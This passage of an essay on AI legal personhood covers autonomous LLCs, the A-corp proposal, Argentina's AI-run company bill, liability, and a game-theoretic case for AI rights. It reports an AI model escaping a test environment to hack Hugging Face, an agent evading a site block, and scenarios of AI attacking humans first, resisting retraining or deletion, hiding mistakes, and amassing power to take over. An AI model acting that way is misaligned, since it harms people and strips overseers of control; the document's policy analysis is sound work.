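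Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that LLC statutes do not allow a company to run forever without members. The statutes assume throughout that a company has members. A legislature would be unlikely to permit permanently memberless companies through a rule about winding up a company that has lost its last member, and Scherer did not think courts would interpret the rule that way.

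Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts rarely strike down a structure that complies with the statute, and that the technique needs to succeed in only one state. He also proposed alternatives, such as two LLCs that are each other's only member. Scherer seems more likely to be right about what legislators meant, but that may not matter much. A founder worried about this could remain a member with a tiny stake and no say, and the program would have just as much control.

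Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in bankruptcy law, accepted that the method works and found it alarming. His *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism, where having a controller that cannot be imprisoned is the greatest advantage. A program could also use a company's respectable identity to trade and accumulate wealth. Governments would struggle to respond, since they often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. Ordinary shell companies raise the same concern about secrecy, but investigators may eventually find the person behind them.

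### The A-corp and the problem of naming one AI

The pension fund's complaint has so far concerned a single trading agent, but it might involve several. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits because the household's traffic has been running through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the route.

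A plaintiff who wanted to sue "the AI" would have to choose a defendant. The model, the trained system that all the copies share, may be running for thousands of unrelated customers. A running instance is more specific, but it may stop running before anyone can serve papers on it. The whole group of AI systems involved might be a better choice, but it could include several companies' products and have no fixed membership.

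Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human, much as banks have to know which customer is behind a payment. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because agents will sometimes cause harm without asking or telling any human, and a penalty deters such an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals. Their reasoning is practical and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

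One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and litigate in its own name. Traditional company law would not quite allow this, since Delaware, for instance, requires corporate directors to be human. The owner of an A-corp gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.

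Thin identity follows from the rule that every A-corp must have an identifiable human owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AI systems need money, energy and above all computing power to achieve anything, and they would hold these through the A-corp. A manager could lose everything by sharing control with the wrong systems, so it would be careful to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. The survivors would behave like single agents with something to lose, and would take precautions to avoid paying damages.

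Suppose the investment firm had set up its trading agent as an A-corp that owned the $2 million account. The pension fund would sue the A-corp. The AI manager would presumably instruct the lawyer, since its certificate lets it take any action the law permits. The $500,000 would come from the A-corp's assets, and the firm's human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The A-corp could also sue the fraudster, this time for its own losses.

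The certificate works well for contracts, because a pension fund can refuse to trade with any system that does not present one. Accidents and break-ins are harder to handle, because the victim cannot check for a certificate beforehand. If an AI entered the contractor's network without using a certificate, its actions would not count as an A-corp's, so the certificate would not help the FBI. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they discuss a public registry and legal mandates. A mandate would have to stop uncertified agents from obtaining computing power or network access, which is a much larger project than creating a new type of company.

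Selection is also slow. Badly run A-corps may die out eventually, but they can harm people in the meantime. The incentive also works only on a system that aims to keep resources for later, and an agent built to finish one short task may not. Balkin's objection applies here as well, though Arbel and colleagues reply that human owners cannot prevent what they never hear about. They also consider the objections that the design treats software too much like people and that it could help AI systems gradually take over the economy.

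Teubner concluded that no individual could be identified in a large enough network of machines, so he proposed a fund to pay victims anyway. The A-corp, by contrast, is an attempt to create an identifiable individual.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a version of this idea on 29 May 2026, in a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a "non-human corporation" that would be run by AI agents or robots, could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders. Articles 258 to 265 of the bill cover decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which follow software rules recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

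Even the DAO, the most autonomous form, would need people in three roles, according to legal analyses of the draft that The Next Web summarised. A human representative would handle any act that requires a person's signature, a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a compliance officer would be needed wherever money-laundering rules apply. A director who configures or supervises an AI system would also remain answerable for what it does.

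In a lawsuit, the non-human corporation would be the named party, and any damages would come first from its assets. The AI could make the decisions about the case, while the representative signed any necessary documents. The promoter's liability would help someone the company failed to pay while it was starting up, but it might not help the pension fund, whose trade went wrong long afterward.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would remove the accountable human from a company's decisions. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

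Milei answered Harari on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He mainly argued that personhood gives an organisation a net worth. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, it becomes more important to identify assets that victims can claim, which he preferred to "no protection at all". These firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. He also thought Harari contradicted himself by saying that an AI would be reckless because nobody can imprison it, but that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei replied that if bankruptcy would be its death, an AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful. As for the Dutch East India Company, he blamed the state, which had given it an army and the power to make treaties.

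A claim against a company with assets is worth something, but the pension fund can already sue the investment firm, which chose the AI and profits from it. A company without shareholders could leave the fund with less than it has now, unless the law also makes the company keep enough money or insurance. The bankruptcy argument has the same weakness as the argument about the A-corp's incentives, since both work only if the AI cares whether the company survives. An AI that did care might hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them.

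Legislators raised similar doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs when Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled, but Ybarra (2026, *Senado*) reported on 11 August that the committee had taken it up again.

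The government backed down a week later. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). iProfesional also reported that the original bill had no such requirement, which seems to conflict with the human roles that the legal analyses found. Both accounts may be true if the representative only signs papers and the promoter is responsible only for setting up the company, since neither would then be responsible for the software's later decisions.

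Bullrich's description was ambiguous. She promised control that was "concrete, physical, human", but she also said that the management body should include at least one *persona jurídica*, a legal entity such as a company. If a company can be the responsible person, that raises the question of whether another automated company would qualify. The final wording had not been settled when she spoke, and she did not expect the full Senate to vote before the second week of September.

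Milei's proposal was still a bill on 27 September. Experts quoted that day in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void that would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity.

### Would a ban on AI personhood stop an AI-run company?

Strictly, the bill would give legal personality to a company and let an AI run it, although ABC Color described it as giving legal personality to AI. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the Inspección General de Justicia, which supervises companies in Buenos Aires, made this point in June in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026). He said that AI is not yet a subject of law in Argentina and that the media had exaggerated what the bill contained. He himself favors giving AI legal personality in order to regulate it.

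When a company is the defendant, its managers can switch to a newer AI model halfway through the case without changing the defendant or its assets. If the AI itself is the defendant, a court has to decide whether the new model is the old one's successor or has no part in the dispute. A company can also lose money and sue to recover it, whether or not the program running it has an inner life.

For the same reason, the nonpersonhood statutes in Idaho and Utah probably do not apply to AI-run companies. An LLC is not an AI, although under Utah's stricter wording a lawyer could more easily argue that a company with no members and a program in control is an AI under another name. That description would be fair for Bayern's company but poor for an A-corp with human owners. But courts ordinarily treat a company as separate from whoever runs it, and both states have adopted versions of the uniform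 act that Bayern relies on.

Ohio's bill would come closer to preventing AI-run companies, since it would bar AI systems from serving as company directors. But an operating agreement can bind a company to follow a program's decisions without appointing the program to any position. A company could also form in another state, whose law would normally govern its internal affairs. A legislature that wanted to prevent AI-run companies would do better to amend its company law to require a human with real authority in every company, including companies formed elsewhere that do business in the state.

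## Arguments for and against letting AI sue and be sued

Legislatures could create any of these statuses, so the question is whether they should. Supporters argue that somebody has to pay when an AI does damage, that powerful AI systems need a reason to cooperate with humans, and that an AI that can suffer harm should have a remedy. People also disagree about timing, since a status that makes little sense for today's systems might suit later ones.

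### Liability when no human is at fault

The liability argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will sometimes cause harm that no human intended or could reasonably have prevented.
2. If liability depends on human fault, the victim gets nothing.
3. The victim should get something.
4. The AI system itself should therefore owe the damages.

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, "in the long run", a legal status for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". These would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply whenever a robot made its own decisions or dealt independently with other people. The resolution was not binding, and it listed electronic personality alongside more modest options such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

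In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and related fields wrote to the European Commission to object to the European Parliament's suggestion of a legal status for robots. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no legal model fitted, because a status based on human personhood would give robots rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, while one based on companies or trusts would still need humans to act for the robot.

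The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because harm can nearly always be traced to someone who built, deployed or interfered with the system. EU law has since focused on those people and companies. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on the suppliers and users of AI systems. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault.

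As that directive shows, the argument is weak because the law can make people pay for harm that was not their fault. The owner of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes no matter how good the cage was, and a legislature can treat the owner of an AI in the same way.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that electronic persons would leave victims worse off. People would use them to avoid liability, and a robot with no one else answerable for it could violate people's rights and have no money to compensate them. Their example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to sue the states instead, but the English courts refused to hold the states liable. Bryson and her co-authors accept that very careful planning might make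 a robot answerable, but warn that both kinds of abuse could arise without such planning.

In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions, as the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier recall in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026). The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

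Even an honest owner would have too little incentive to prevent losses. Suppose the trading agent were a legal person with $50,000 of its own. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it will misread a delivery date and cost the pension fund $500,000. A check costing $20,000 would remove the risk, and it is worth buying because it avoids an expected loss of $50,000. But the agent can never lose more than its $50,000, so skipping the check costs it only $5,000 a year on average. The agent skips the check because that is less than the $20,000 price. When the trade goes wrong, the fund collects $50,000 and bears the other $450,000 itself.

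Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that requiring every AI entity to hold a minimum amount of capital would fail (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread one business over many of them, and a victim can recover money only from the one that did the damage.

Many of these entities will also run on the same model. Suppose a hundred of them each face the pension-fund risk. If their mistakes are independent, an insurer can plan for about ten claims a year, worth $5 million. If the risk is a single defect in the model they share, there will be no claims in most years and a hundred in a bad year, worth $50 million, while the entities own only $5 million between them. Capital rules borrowed from insurance may not help. A rule that requires enough money to survive 99.5% of years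 does not cover a shared failure that happens once in three hundred years, so preventing that failure would not reduce the money anyone must hold.

Zucca would add up liability across entities under common control. He would also make model developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for it. For the incentives to be right, the developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the entities could not pay. With that backing, an AI entity could be a convenient first defendant, but most of the money would come from a company that victims can already sue.

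Courts still attribute what AI agents do to people. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that Perplexity's shopping agent was not allowed on its site. Perplexity let users keep sending the agent and avoided Amazon's block by leaving out the label that would have identified it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. In early August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected that order. As Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains, the court held that a person, not the agent, is "accessing" a computer under the Act, though it can be hard to tell which person.

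The ruling concerns one statute at an early stage of one case, and finding the right person does not make that person liable. In July an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Techdirt reported a general view that nobody had violated the hacking law, because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. The incident is close to the kind of case that would support the liability argument. But Stanger and Schneier call the test "poorly controlled", and carelessness is enough for an ordinary negligence claim against OpenAI. Making the model a defendant would add nothing unless it had money of its own.

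### Rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein, who wrote the A-corp proposal with a third author, defend letting AI systems sue for a different reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans would be safer if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them.

The argument concerns an AI whose goals conflict with human goals. It can reason strategically and has "moderate" power, so it might win a fight with humanity but could easily lose. It does not have to be conscious. Current law lets its owner delete or retrain it at will, and a company has good reason to replace a system that wastes resources on its own goals. The AI can predict this, so it has a reason to attack first, and humans can predict that too.

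Salib and Goldstein model the result as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans". For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers are illustrative, and the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had held back.

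Threatening to punish the AIs does not help keep the peace, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted keeps the peace only if it leaves the AIs with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting and humans with more than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs, which takes more than 4,000 in total. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is not enough to satisfy both conditions.

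Trade can create new value. An ordinary sale is a small prisoner's dilemma too, since each side would like to take what the other offers and give nothing back. A court changes that by making the defaulter pay. Here the buyer's payoff comes first:

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
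| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Both perform | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

If contracts are enforceable, both sides do best by keeping their word. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Each sale is worth only 3 to each side, but sales can be repeated, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. A contract not to attack would be useless because no court would be left to enforce it after an attack, but a court can enforce a contract for one vaccine. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns. It also needs the right to sue, since otherwise the other side could break the contract or destroy its property without penalty.

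In the new game, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, so an AI that expects humans to attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that granting the rights would signal that humans mean to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the conflict as having both equilibria even without new rights. Peace is then possible without them, as long as the AI expects to gain less from fighting than from cooperating.

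The figure of 1,667 also assumes that a sale next year is worth as much as a sale today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting future gains would generally just mean more sales, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each sale is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. An AI that trades once a day would do better to attack if it sees more than about a 20% chance each year that the trading will end. An AI that trades thousands of times a day would have much less reason to attack.

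Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might for a long time, even if AI systems become better than them at everything, because an AI whose time is very valuable could still gain by paying humans to maintain its servers. They admit that this argument fails if the energy that keeps humans alive is worth more to the AI than the work humans do.

The most serious problem for Salib and Goldstein is that an AI that can trade gets richer. It could use the money to become so powerful that it no longer needs or fears humans, and then attack them. In response, Salib and Goldstein would impose legal duties on AI systems, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence and on improving themselves without human oversight. They would also give AI systems no right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private. These duties matter at least as much as the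 rights do, and regulators would have to enforce them against systems that may be skilled enough at hiding money to evade them.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, doubt that AI systems' rights would stop at suing and being sued. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that giving AI systems rights means losing control over them, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. An AI with a few rights can argue tirelessly for more. If AI systems ever got the vote, they could copy themselves and outvote everyone else.

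The voting example is a weak objection to Salib and Goldstein, who consider political rights unnecessary. Companies have sued people for centuries without getting the vote. But companies in the United States have acquired the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that ran one could use that right. This would make a ban on buying political influence hard to maintain. According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is already exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely. Some advocates want more than Salib and Goldstein do. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. An AI that owned its weights could presumably refuse retraining.

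Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of every AI system, that developers register their systems, and that courts be able to read the reasons for an AI's decisions. This is the safer policy as long as humans can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein discuss what to do if humans cannot enforce it.

### AI systems that can suffer harm

The argument from interests is the closest to the usual case for giving animals legal standing. If something can suffer harm that matters for its own sake, the law should offer a remedy, and a remedy is of little use unless someone can go to court for it. Some future AI systems may be able to suffer such harm, so they, or someone acting for them, should be able to sue.

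Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compare three ways to classify an AI:

| Status | Who could sue over harm to the AI? | What rights would it have? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Its owner, for the owner's loss | None |
| Fictional person, like a company | The legal person, on the AI's behalf | Rights that the law can restrict or withdraw, such as contract |
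| Non-fictional person, like a human | The AI itself | Rights that the law cannot withdraw, such as life, due process and freedom from slavery |

Alexander and colleagues judge these options by coherence, meaning whether the law makes sense as a whole. They expect classifying AI systems as objects to cause trouble when people try to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance. Fictional personhood also fits AI poorly. When a legislature makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. If an AI had the same status, the organisation could presumably collect damages even after the developer had deleted the AI.

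They tentatively conclude that non-fictional personhood may be best for at least some advanced systems, while the object category was adequate for those that existed in 2025. They also think hybrids will fail and the law must choose one of the three categories. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take nearly the opposite view. Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle, which they think societies can take apart to solve particular problems. Coherence is an odd test for this argument in any case, because if an AI can suffer, that is a better reason to protect it than making family law more coherent.

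Stanger and Schneier hold that rights belong to humans and that companies must answer for the machines they build. Much of their evidence concerns companies that claim legal protection for their AI's output but avoid responsibility for it. Elon Musk's xAI told a Colorado court that the output of its chatbot Grok was protected speech. When Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update, and the apology appeared under Grok's own name. Stanger and Schneier want companies to be liable for what their automated systems produce unless a human adopts the output as their own. A Munich court took a step toward this in May 2026, when it provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI summary that falsely accused two publishers of running scams.

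These arguments are good reasons to hold companies liable, but they do not show that an AI could never suffer harm. A legislature could make developers liable for everything their systems do and still let a guardian sue a developer for cruelty to one of its systems. Protecting people would conflict with protecting the AI if, for example, a court ordered a developer to retrain a dangerous system that had a right not to be changed.

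A more direct reply is that protecting an AI does not require letting it sue. Public officials enforce animal-cruelty laws, and they could enforce similar laws for software. That would be enough as long as officials took the job seriously. Hoel and Aguirre would avoid the problem by building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they are, their experience is not unified or lasting enough for personhood. Their proposal is sensible if anyone can work out which designs have little capacity for consciousness, but much of the science needed for that is missing, and a court would need the same science to decide whether an AI had suffered.

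### Incoherent or premature?

People who oppose letting AI sue and be sued may think the idea is incoherent, because an AI is the wrong kind of thing to have rights or duties, or premature, because no existing AI is suitable. Better AI would answer only the second objection. The experts who wrote to the European Commission in 2018 raised both. Their remark about exaggerated capabilities is now out of date, but their point that a company needs people behind it still applies. Chesterman's view that no state should create AI persons "for now" is about timing, whereas Stanger and Schneier object in principle.

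Companies can sue and be sued even though they feel nothing, so it is hard to argue that giving AI systems only that capacity would be incoherent. The objection is stronger against rights meant to protect the holder's own welfare, if the holder has none.

In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms to the government, published a discussion paper on AI and the law that makes no proposals. The paper explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and describes granting personality to some of them as a potentially radical option. Doing so might fill gaps where no person is liable, but developers might also use it to escape liability. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that AI was developing fast enough to make it worth discussing. The Commission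 has since taken up more conventional questions in its reform programme, including product liability and automated decisions by public bodies.

Salib and Goldstein give the strongest reason not to wait. Legal change is slow, and they argue that rights help only while AI systems are moderately powerful. In their view, rights come too late for a system that can defeat humanity with little loss to itself, and do little good but also little harm for a weak one. The claim about weak systems is nearly true by definition, because they do not count a system as weak if some extra money would make it dangerous. A legislature would have to judge whether an actual system is weak in that sense, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how easily developers can misjudge what a system will do.

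Granting AI systems legal status too early would also be hard to reverse, because an AI with property could spend it on lawyers and lobbyists to defend its status, and people who had signed contracts with it would want them honoured. A legislature could limit the damage by granting the status to a few registered systems for a fixed period, with the developer liable for any debts they could not pay. But a known expiry date would weaken the safety argument, which depends on both sides expecting the trade to continue.
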